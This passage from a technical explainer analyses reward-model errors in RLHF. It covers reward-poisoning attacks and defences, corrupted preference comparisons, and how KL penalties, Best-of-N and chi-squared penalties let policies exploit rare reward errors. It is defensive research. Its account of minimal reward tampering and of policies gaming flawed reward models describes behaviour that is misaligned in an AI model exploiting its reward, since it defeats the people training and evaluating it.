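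Accepting any policy from a permitted set, instead of requiring one target policy, allows more outcomes but makes the smallest reward change much harder to compute. With one target policy, the constraints are linear and must all hold at once. With a permitted set, the designer also has to choose which of the policies to make optimal, and there can be exponentially many. Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reward change whose size is within a factor of nearly √(|S| · |A|) of the smallest possible, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

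The difficulty disappears when actions don't influence which state comes next, as with single responses to prompts. The policy that requires the smallest reward change then takes the permitted action with the highest original reward in each state. If the designer in the four-response example wanted to rule out B, the best replacement would be A, which would need a reward change of Euclidean size 0.14 plus whatever the margin adds. The general formula for this case, like the equation for x above, balances the reward added to the chosen action against the rewards taken from the others.

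For other tasks, they propose a local search that starts from the best permitted policy and tries alternatives that need a smaller reward change. In one simulated environment, the original reward favored walking on grass that the designer wanted to preserve. Making the best route that avoided the grass optimal gave a score of 9.46, which combines the size of the reward change with the reward lost, so lower is better. The search found a route to a different goal that earned less reward but needed a smaller change, for a score of 7.92.

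### Working back to the original reward

An agent that suspects tampering can try to reverse the attacker's optimisation. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker made the smallest Euclidean change that gives the target policy a lead of ε. The agent sees only the altered reward, but it can find the target policy because that policy is optimal under the altered reward. It can then look for the original rewards that the attacker could have started from.

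In the four-response example, the smallest reward change that makes D best by a margin of 0.1 has a Euclidean norm of 0.75.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Altered reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An attacker who wants the smallest change stops as soon as D leads by 0.1, so any response the attacker had to lower trails D by exactly 0.1. Here, A and B trail by that amount. C trails by 0.3, so the attacker had no reason to change it. In the possible original rewards, A is higher by some amount, B is higher by some amount, and D is lower by the sum of the two. Amounts of 0.2 and 0.4 recover the true reward, but the agent can't tell them apart from any other amounts, including zero.

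The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over all these possibilities. This policy must give A and B at least as much probability as D. Otherwise its expected reward could be arbitrarily low, because there is no limit on how far the attacker may have raised D. Of the policies that meet this condition, the one with the highest altered reward answers A, B and D a third of the time each. Its expected reward is 0.533 under the altered reward and under every possible original.

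Always answering D would earn nothing under the true reward, so the defence helps considerably, but it still earns less than the reference policy, which earns 0.60. Splitting the answers between A and B would earn 0.8, but the agent can't know this, because the same split would earn only 0.5 if nobody had tampered with the reward. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in general, the defence policy earns at least as much under the true reward as under the altered one.

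In practice the agent may know only an upper limit on the margin. If the limit is high enough, the agent can infer the margin from the smallest gap in the altered reward, and the defence works as before. If the agent believes that the margin is at most 0.05, it finds no response that close to D, concludes that the reward is genuine, and always answers D. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a larger margin, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the Euclidean size of the reward change from 0.75 to 1.07. If the limit is very high, an agent with an unaltered reward function may give up some reward to protect itself against an attack that never happened. With the numbers in the table, it would earn 0.533 instead of 0.6.

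The defence also depends on finding gaps of exactly the same size. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the altered rewards, the agent missed some of the actions that the attacker had made look worse, and it performed less well, though still better than with no defence. Accidental errors in a trained reward model would not normally produce equal gaps.

### Corrupted comparisons

In RLHF, anyone who wants to change the policy through feedback has to manipulate the comparisons. Manipulated feedback is a realistic concern. Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its 2016 release.

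Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a few corrupted comparisons could be enough to change the optimal policy. Suppose the developers in the four-response example collect 10,000 comparisons, about 20 of which contain D. If people choose according to the true reward, D wins about 7 of these. If it wins 12 instead, and the remaining comparisons determine the other scores accurately, D's fitted score is slightly above B's. Changing five choices, or one in 2,000, is then enough to make always answering D the optimal policy.

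A test on clean comparisons would expose this fault no better than it would expose the altered reward at the start of the example. Forcing A would require changing far more choices, because thousands of honest comparisons already determine how A compares with B.

The calculation assumes a separate score for every response. In a neural reward model, unaltered comparisons of similar answers could outweigh the five changed ones. The corruption could also spread to a whole class of bad responses, which would make it easier to detect in a test but also easier for the optimiser to find.

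Inspecting the comparisons may not reveal whether anyone tampered with them. D would win at least 12 of its 20 comparisons by chance about 2% of the time. In a data set with thousands of rare responses, dozens of results that nobody tampered with would look just as suspicious.

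## How KL penalties and Best-of-N sampling respond to reward errors

Under the altered reward, an unrestricted optimiser always answers D. Developers usually restrict it either by training the policy with a KL penalty or by leaving the reference policy unchanged and using Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Both methods limit the damage from a rare error. The size of the error matters under a KL penalty, whereas Best-of-N is affected only by how the error changes the ranking of responses.

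### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Let β be the weight of the penalty. The policy then maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))).

The products π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, makes them a policy. The objective then equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from that policy. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero if two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The optimal policy is therefore

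π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula, but its β is the inverse of the penalty weight.

With the altered reward from the four-response example, the formula gives these policies. C never gets more than 0.4%.

| Penalty weight | A | B | D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 54% | 1.5% | 0.80 |
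| 0.05 | 9% | 84% | 6% | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.01% | 40% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.004 |

As the KL weight β falls, the expected true reward rises from the reference policy's 0.60 to a peak of about 0.83 near β = 0.057, then drops sharply. The reference policy makes B 100 times as likely as D, so D becomes more likely than B when e^(0.1/β) exceeds 100, which happens at β below about 0.022.

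More generally, a response with reference probability p becomes more likely than B once its score exceeds B's by β · log(0.1/p). This lead grows only logarithmically as p shrinks, so rarity offers little protection. At a penalty weight of 0.05, a one-in-a-million response needs a lead of 0.58 and a one-in-a-trillion response needs 1.27. If such a response has a true reward of 0, the errors that produce these leads add only about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹² to the mean squared error. So for any fixed penalty weight, if scores have no upper limit, a reward model can have an arbitrarily small mean squared error and still lead the optimal policy to put most of its probability on a bad response.

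If no score can exceed 1, however, no response can score more than 0.1 above B, and a weight of 0.05 keeps every response with a reference probability below 1.35% less likely than B. This protection depends on B being fairly common and already scoring close to the limit. With scores between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.05, the formula can make a response up to e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as likely as before. Huang and colleagues also cite their earlier result that the KL-penalised policy can fall short of the best achievable guarantee for a given mean squared error, whatever the weight.

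### Errors with heavy tails

How badly a KL penalty can fail depends on how common extreme scores are. Kwa and colleagues write the modelled reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the probability of a value above t is larger than e^(−at) once t is large enough. Power-law and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

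Their first theorem says that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and let T(t) be the probability that the reference policy's score exceeds t. Raise that probability to c/t for some constant c, and keep the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold. The average score then rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the responses now score at least t. The KL divergence is at most about

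(c/t) · log(1/T(t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. For an exponential distribution the divergence stays near c, and for a normal distribution it grows without limit.

The KL divergence needed to raise the average score by 150 varies enormously across the three distributions in the next table, though all have standard deviations of roughly 1.

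| Scores under the reference policy | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 11,250 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 145 |
| Power law, T(t) = 1/t³ | 0.003, or less with a higher threshold |

In the power-law case, the policy raises the probability of scores above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000.

The result also applies to language models because a text's score depends only on the finished text. The construction fixes the probability of every complete text, which determines the probability of each next token. The divergence over complete texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, so the token-level divergences are small too.

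A second theorem shows that if the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy, a KL divergence close to zero keeps its average close to the reference policy's. The modelled reward can therefore go to infinity while the true reward doesn't improve at all, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the harm, because the policy loses the gains optimisation could have brought but isn't much worse than the reference policy. In the power-law example, the two behave the same 9,999 times out of 10,000.

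The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a policy. With a fixed penalty weight and a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite, so the objective has no maximum and the formula for the optimal policy doesn't define one. Kwa and colleagues think that the modelled reward and the KL divergence would then probably both keep growing, and that the true reward might grow with them. They expect worse results if developers cap the divergence or adjust the weight to hold it at a target. They consider a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the modelled reward, lowering the quality of ordinary answers reduces that reward far less than exploiting the reward model less often would. This argument is plausible, but they don't prove it for a real training algorithm.

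No language-model reward is strictly heavy-tailed, because a limited context window allows only finitely many texts and therefore a maximum score. In practice, the risk of exploitation depends on how high a text scores relative to how improbable it is under the reference model. Suppose a text has reference probability q and scores s above the average, and a policy returns it with a small probability α. The average score rises by αs and the KL divergence by about α · log(α/q). With a KL penalty coefficient of β, the exploit raises the penalized objective if s is greater than β · log(α/q).

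When rewards are bounded, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy can't gain much expected reward. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the expected reward can rise by at most R · √(KL/2). With R = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.003, that is less than 0.04. The inequality limits losses of true reward in the same way. Developers could therefore clip the reward scores, but clipping introduces new errors when the true reward takes extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would stop distinguishing between a large loss and a ruinous one.

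### Light tails and independent errors

The more favorable theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* assumes that the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without limit as the weight of the KL penalty falls towards zero.

The printed proof has a gap. It splits the responses at the median score and derives an inequality whose right-hand side contains half the expected true reward, which it then takes to be infinite, although that is what it sets out to prove. The formula for the optimal policy gives a simpler argument. If V is the true reward and X the error, the exponential factor splits into

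e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β).

Since V and X are independent under the reference policy, they remain independent after this reweighting, and the distribution of V changes exactly as it would if there were no error. A smaller β favors higher values of V more strongly, and since V has no upper limit here, its average grows without bound as β approaches zero. This holds if the tails are lighter than every exponential, like those of a normal distribution. With exactly exponential tails, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

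A reward error that is independent of the true reward increases the optimal policy's KL divergence without changing its average true reward. Suppose the true reward and the error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5. The optimal policy raises the average true reward by 2 and the average error by 8. Without the error, the average true reward would still rise by 2, but the KL divergence would be 2 nats instead of 10.

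These results all assume that the error is independent of the true reward. The altered reward in the four-response example violates this assumption completely, because its only error is on the response with the lowest true reward. The true reward in that example is also bounded. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence too, and they show that one natural weaker assumption is not enough. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, so the reward model is unbiased, but only responses of middling quality have any error. The true reward V is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error X is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise.

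Selecting for very high scores then yields almost only middling responses with large errors. The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it should be 1. Responses at the upper end of the middling range need slightly smaller errors to pass a high threshold, so as the threshold rises, they come to make up nearly all of the responses selected. The objection still holds after this correction, because the average true reward levels off at 1 however strong the selection, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

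Dependence between the reward error and the true reward may also explain why strong optimisation lowers the true reward even when a reward model's scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that policies optimised for large errors activate features that people dislike, and that this caused the overoptimisation Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

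### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested whether a heavy-tailed reward error could make a KL penalty fail in actual training. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO. They treated a learned reward model's scores as the true reward and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how many times a response contained the word "the". The training software adjusted the penalty weight to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they contained it in huge numbers, and the reward including this error passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this. The experiment shows that an adaptive KL penalty can fail against an extreme error, but because the error was artificial, it does not show that trained reward models contain such errors.

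They looked for heavy tails in two existing reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the tails may still have been light. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts that Llama 2 7B-chat wrote after five random tokens. This last test is the most relevant because a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than a random one.

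Little can be learned from samples of this size about events rarer than about one in 10,000, and an optimiser can reach much rarer ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran a gradient-guided search for 133-token texts that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring text scored 2.24, but Llama's log-probability for it was −1,339.7. A policy that returned this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats.

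The paper gives the resulting gain in average score as 0.0257. That is correct if Llama's average score is −0.3329, but the printed formula uses +0.3329, which would make the gain 0.0190. The formula for the KL divergence beside it is also missing a minus sign, so the +0.3329 is probably a typo. Either gain is tiny. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's responses. If the scores are normally distributed, those responses all score at least about 4.7 standard deviations above the average.

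The search is only moderate evidence against exploitable tails. It maximised the score without regard to probability, so it could have missed texts that score lower but that Llama is far more likely to write. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The tests date from 2024 and cover only two reward models, both small by current standards.

### Best-of-N on the four responses

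Best-of-N sampling returns D if any of the N draws is D, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. If no draw is D, it returns B if B was drawn, otherwise A if A was drawn, and otherwise C.

| N | Probability of D | Expected true reward | True win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.82 | 82% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.86 | 91% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.81 | 86% |
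| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 | 35% |

A few dozen draws almost always include B and rarely include D. The expected true reward peaks at 0.865 when N is 30, higher than the KL-penalised policy achieves at any weight. By N = 1,000, Best-of-N does much worse than the reference policy.

The example favours Best-of-N because Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the scores. If the altered reward of D were 100 instead of 1, the table would stay the same, but the policy under a KL penalty would answer D 95% of the time even at a penalty weight of 10.

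Best-of-N also limits the change in every response's probability. It can return a response only if that response is among the N draws, so no response can become more than N times as likely as before. This is a much stronger restriction than a limit on KL divergence. Aminian and colleagues cite a bound of

log N − 1 + 1/N

on the KL divergence of Best-of-N, which is about 2.7 nats for N = 40. A policy with a divergence of 2.7 nats could answer D 49% of the time, but Best-of-N with 40 draws can't do so more than 4% of the time.

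Aminian and colleagues study soft Best-of-N, which combines the two methods. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r(y)/β). As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary Best-of-N, and as N grows with β fixed, it approaches the KL-penalised policy. With 1,000 draws and β = 0.1, it returns D only about 1.5% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.80 instead of 0.33. Aminian and colleagues report that this smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor. Unlike ordinary Best-of-N, however, soft Best-of-N is sensitive to the size of the error. If D scored 100, it would return D almost every time D appeared among the draws.

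They measure reward error in a way that reflects this sensitivity, by replacing the mean squared error with

β · log E[e^((r*(y) − r̂(y))²/β)],

averaged over the reference policy's responses. For large β this is close to the mean squared error, and as β approaches zero it approaches the largest squared error. For the altered reward, it is 0.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.86 at β = 0.02, while the mean squared error is 0.001. But, like the largest error, it is hard to estimate from samples.

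### Heavy tails and Best-of-N

Heavy-tailed reward errors can harm Best-of-N by pushing more bad responses to the top, even though the size of an error makes no difference once a response ranks first. Kwa and colleagues analyse a closely related method that accepts only responses whose modelled reward, the true reward plus an error, exceeds a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward of accepted responses approaches the average with no threshold. This happens because a very high modelled reward is nearly always due to one extreme error, so it is almost no evidence about the true reward. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of accepted responses grows without limit.

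They also simulated Best-of-N for N up to 65,536, with 100 trials each. The true reward had a standard deviation of 2, and the error had a standard deviation of 1, except when it followed the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. With normally distributed errors, the true reward of the chosen response kept rising with N. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it peaked and began to fall around N = 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. They place the sixth peak around 100,000, beyond the largest N they say they tested. With Lévy errors, Best-of-N never produced a meaningful improvement.

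The errors in these simulations were independent of the true reward and mostly smaller than the differences in true reward. Best-of-N still failed at moderate values of N, so it can fail even when the reward model doesn't systematically score bad responses higher than good ones.

### How the regret depends on N

The theory of Huang and colleagues describes the same rise and fall in terms of mean squared error (MSE). Let ε be the square root of the MSE, R the highest possible reward, and C the coverage coefficient of the policy that Best-of-N is competing with. If N is large enough, their first theorem on Best-of-N bounds its regret relative to that policy by a constant times

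R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · MSE).

The first term reflects the risk of drawing no good response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second reflects the reward model's errors. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most N, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the average error on the returned responses is at most √(N · MSE). In the four-response example, the average error is 0.04 for 40 draws, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.63 for 1,000 draws, against a limit of 1.

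Huang and colleagues derive the first term by imagining a second procedure that uses the same N draws to imitate the competing policy. It accepts each draw with a probability proportional to how much more likely the competing policy is to produce it than the reference policy, up to a cap. With enough draws, the accepted response is distributed almost as if it came from the competing policy. Best-of-N always returns a response that scores at least as high as the one this procedure picks from the same batch. Best-of-N can therefore do worse than the competing policy only if the imitation is imperfect or the scores are wrong.

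The best N balances the two terms. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of C, it is about ε^(−2/3) and gives a regret of about ε^(2/3). The lower bound for every algorithm is smaller, proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, the Best-of-N rate is 0.01 and the lower-bound rate is 0.001.

A second theorem shows that a tighter analysis couldn't improve the slower rate. For every N, some combination of reference policy, reward model and true reward gives Best-of-N a regret of about ε^(2/3) or more, even though the competing policy has a small coverage coefficient. If N is small, the draws contain too few good responses for any selection rule to avoid a regret of about 1/N. If N is large, Best-of-N finds rare responses with mistakenly high scores, and its regret is about √(N · MSE). With ε = 0.001 and N = 100, both expressions equal 0.01, and any other N makes one of them larger.

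The difficult combination can differ for each N, so the theorem rules out choosing N well from the coverage coefficient and the MSE alone. Developers may do better if they can use human judgments to compare the outputs for several values of N. This check is also more likely to expose a fault like D than a test on the reference policy's responses, because Best-of-N with 40 draws returns D nearly 40 times as often.

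Best-of-N matches the best possible rate, up to a logarithm, if the ratio of the competing policy's probability to the reference probability is never much larger than its average for any response. A policy that always gives the same response meets this condition, because it has only one ratio. So does a policy that chooses among all correct answers in proportion to their reference probabilities. Under this condition, the chance of drawing no good response falls exponentially as N grows. In the four-response example, the chance that 40 draws don't include B is 1.5%.

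### Best-of-N on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested Best-of-N on about 1,000 problems from the test split of GSM8K, a set of short school maths problems. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For each problem, they generated about 20,000 responses from each of several language models, then repeatedly drew N of these and returned the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy at N = 8,192, relative to the language model on its own.

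| Language model | OpenAssistant (1.4B) | Gemma-based (2B) | Llama-based (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |

With the OpenAssistant reward model, accuracy rose with N and then fell below its starting point, while the average score of the chosen responses kept rising. The standard errors were between 1.1 and 2.0 percentage points, so the declines are unlikely to be due to chance. The three larger reward models still improved accuracy after thousands of draws.

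The OpenAssistant model in this experiment was built on Pythia 1.4B, like the one whose scores Kwa and colleagues found to be approximately normal. The two models may not be identical, and Kwa and colleagues tested theirs on random tokens, so the results aren't directly comparable. Together, though, they fit the view that light-tailed scores offer little protection if the errors favour wrong answers.

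Huang and colleagues also plotted the scores for one problem. ArmoRM gave some wrong answers high scores, but the highest-scoring answer was correct, so Best-of-N would always have selected a correct answer with a large enough N. An error on a common wrong answer doesn't harm Best-of-N if a correct answer still scores higher.

When they chose N well, Best-of-N performed about as well as their own algorithm, which penalises rare responses more strongly. They attribute this to the rewards being either 0 or 1, a case where their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. The experiment confirms that too large an N can do harm, but it doesn't test the claim that Best-of-N is inferior when responses vary in quality by degrees.

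### Win rate instead of expected reward

Sriraman and Block argue that the inferiority of Best-of-N depends on how one measures success. As described earlier, they replace expected true reward with win rate against the reference policy, and MSE with pairwise error. Let e be the pairwise error. Their main theorem says that Best-of-N falls short of a competing policy's win rate by at most a constant times

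N · e · log(1/e) + Σ max(π(y) − M · π_ref(y), 0), with M = N/log(1/e).

The first term grows with N because Best-of-N can make misranked responses up to N times as common. The sum is the part of the competing policy's probability that can't be matched when no response can become more than M times as likely. For the policy that always answers B, the sum is 1 − 0.1M until M reaches 10, and zero after that. With a pairwise error of 0.002, the sum is zero once N is at least 63.

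If the competing policy has a coverage coefficient of C, the sum is at most C/M. Choosing N to balance the terms then gives a shortfall of about √(C · e), ignoring logarithmic factors. A lower bound of the same form holds for every algorithm that can only sample from the reference policy and look up scores and probabilities. Judged by win rate, a well-tuned Best-of-N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is never exactly true of text but is a reasonable approximation when every long response is extremely rare.

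The two papers don't contradict each other, because their analyses assume limits on different reward errors and use different objectives, expected reward in one and win rate in the other. The reward functions for which Best-of-N performs badly in Huang and colleagues' theory have large errors on a few unlikely responses. These errors can greatly reduce expected reward but hardly affect the win rate. If all rewards are 0 or 1, the two objectives are equivalent, since the win rate is then ½ plus half the gain in expected reward. The results on GSM8K therefore don't show which analysis better describes open-ended tasks such as writing or conversation.

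Too large an N is harmful by both measures. In the four-response example, the win rate peaks at 91% for an N of about 35 and falls to 35% for N = 1,000. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning one at random from the top N/M by score. As N grows, the result approaches a fixed policy that samples from the best-scoring 1/M of the reference policy's responses, so more draws no longer cause more exploitation. With M = 10 and a very large N, this policy returns D 1% of the time and B 99% of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.89, higher than ordinary Best-of-N reaches for any N, and its win rate is 94%. Sriraman and Block also prove that Huang and colleagues' algorithm can fall short of this one by any factor on win rate. Developers still have to choose M, and in this example M = 1,000 would always return D.

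Win rate is most suitable as a measure when bad responses are disappointing rather than harmful. If D's true reward were −100 instead of 0, Best-of-N with 40 draws would still have a win rate of 91%, but its expected true reward would be −3.06, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy.

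## Chi-squared penalties and optimising for the worst plausible reward

The KL penalty for always giving one response grows only with the logarithm of that response's rarity. In the four-response example, the KL divergence is 2.3 for always answering B and 6.9 for always answering D, although D is a hundred times rarer. The corresponding chi-squared divergences are 4.5 and 499.5. For a response with a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about 500,000.

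Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. Multiplying out the square gives

½ · (C(π) − 1),

where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. The average error that a policy encounters is at most √(C(π) · MSE), as shown earlier, so the penalty directly limits how far optimisation can magnify a small error on the data.

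### The optimal policy and its threshold

With a penalty weight of β, the policy maximises its expected score minus β · (C(π) − 1)/2. A small increase in π(y) raises the expected score at the rate r̂(y) and the penalty at the rate β · π(y)/π_ref(y). At the optimum, the difference between these two rates is the same for every response that the policy gives, because otherwise shifting probability between them would help. If λ is this common difference, the optimal policy is

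π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response that scores below the threshold λ gets no probability, and above the threshold the probability ratio rises in a straight line with the score. Under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

Take the altered reward and β = 0.02. Only B and D score above the threshold, so

0.1 · (0.9 − λ) + 0.001 · (1 − λ) = 0.02,

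which gives λ ≈ 0.703. B then gets 98.5% of the probability and D gets 1.5%.

| Penalty weight | A | B | D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 31% | 0.4% | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 48% | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 89% | 11% | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 led to D 60% of the time, but the KL and chi-squared weights aren't directly comparable because they multiply different quantities. A fairer comparison uses each penalty's best weight, which gives an expected true reward of 0.89 for chi-squared and 0.83 for KL. The chi-squared penalty is also easier to tune in this example, because it keeps the expected true reward above 0.8 for weights from about 0.001 to 0.045, a 45-fold range, while the KL penalty does so only from about 0.04 to 0.1.

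With a chi-squared penalty, an error on a rare response can no longer do much harm without noticeably raising the mean squared error (MSE). To get half of the probability at β = 0.02, a one-in-a-million response would have to score 10,000 above the threshold. If its true reward were 0 and the threshold were at least 0, that error would add at least 100 to the MSE. Under the same two conditions, a response with reference probability p can get at most √(p · MSE)/β of the probability. For an MSE of 0.001 and β = 0.02, the limit is 5% for a one-in-a-thousand response and 0.16% for a one-in-a-million response.

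The penalty also removes the troublesome term from the regret bound. Let C be the coverage coefficient of a competing policy and Ĉ that of the penalised policy. Since the penalised policy maximises the objective, the competitor's expected score can be higher by at most β(C − Ĉ)/2. Adding the errors that the two policies encounter gives

regret ≤ √(C · MSE) + βC/2 + [√(Ĉ · MSE) − βĈ/2].

The expression in square brackets is at most MSE/(2β) for any Ĉ, so the bound depends only on the competitor's coverage. Setting β to √(MSE/C) makes the bound 2√(C · MSE). Huang and colleagues' lower bound for every algorithm has the same form, with ¼ in place of 2. If the competitor always answers B, C is 10, the best β is 0.01 and the regret is at most 0.2, compared with an actual regret of 0.018.

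### Sampling from the penalised policy

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers applied the chi-squared penalty during training. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, leaves the language model unchanged and approximates the penalised policy by sampling, as Best-of-N does.

The algorithm first draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate the threshold, which is the λ at which max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) averages 1 over the sample. Sorting the scores makes this quick. It then uses rejection sampling on a second batch of N responses, going through them in order and returning the first one it accepts. The probability of accepting a response is proportional to max(0, r̂ − λ), scaled so that a response with the highest possible score is always accepted. If the algorithm accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference policy.

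In the four-response example with β = 0.02, the algorithm accepts every draw of D, 66% of draws of B, and no draws of A or C. It takes about 15 draws on average to accept a response, and the chance that it accepts nothing in 100 draws is about one in a thousand.

Best-of-N compares all N responses, so every extra draw is another chance to find D. InferenceTimePessimism stops at the first response it accepts, so extra draws only make its estimate of λ more accurate and give it more responses to consider if it has accepted none so far. If scores lie between 0 and R, the penalised policy never makes a response more than R/β + 1 times as likely as it was under the base policy, however large N is.

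Their main theorem says that if N is at least a constant times (R/β) · log(R/(βε)), where ε is the square root of the MSE, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C · MSE) + βC + MSE/β.

These are the three terms of the bound above, with an allowance for sampling error. N doesn't appear in them, so more draws can't push the regret above this limit. Performance can still decline as N grows because, as Huang and colleagues note, the algorithm may start out better than its guarantee and lose some of that lead.

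With the best β, the chi-squared method needs about R√C/ε draws, ignoring logarithms. A second theorem shows that any algorithm of this kind needs at least about 1/ε draws to reach the best possible regret. For ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 draws, whereas Best-of-N needs about 100 to reach its own, worse guarantee. Rejection sampling from a KL-penalised policy may need e^(R/β) draws. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is nearly 500 million, while the chi-squared version needs about 20 times a logarithmic factor.

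Developers still have to choose β, and the best value depends on C and the MSE, which they usually don't know.

### Results on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with a budget of 8,192 draws. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the language model alone, with InferenceTimePessimism first and Best-of-N second. They used 512 problems from MATH, whose problems are harder than GSM8K's.

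| Language model | GSM8K, OpenAssistant | GSM8K, ArmoRM | MATH, OpenAssistant | MATH, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 / −5.6 | +12.4 / +13.1 | +3.4 / +3.3 | +26.7 / +21.7 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 / −3.1 | +4.8 / +5.9 | −1.9 / −4.9 | +12.7 / +8.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | +5.2 / −4.4 | +29.7 / +30.5 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | +4.2 / −12.1 | +53.2 / +63.7 | +10.3 / −20.1 | +91.4 / +102.1 |

With the weak OpenAssistant reward model, the penalty prevented nearly all of the damage that Best-of-N did. With the stronger ArmoRM, it didn't help consistently, and for Mistral 7B on GSM8K it lowered the score by about 10 points, far more than the standard errors of 1.8. Many of the other differences aren't statistically significant.

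The comparison favours the penalty because Huang and colleagues report the best β for each case but fix N at a value too large for Best-of-N with a poor reward model. Performance rose steadily with N for a range of β, although avoiding overoptimisation entirely usually took some tuning. At small β, accuracy dipped in places, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a shortcut they took in the experiments. They returned the Best-of-N response whenever rejection sampling accepted nothing.

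All of these tasks have true rewards of 0 or 1, which favours Best-of-N. Huang and colleagues also ran a small test on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With 128 prompts and five repetitions, the results were too noisy to show which method was better. The claim that the penalty helps when quality varies by degrees therefore remains untested.

### When only the ranking is reliable

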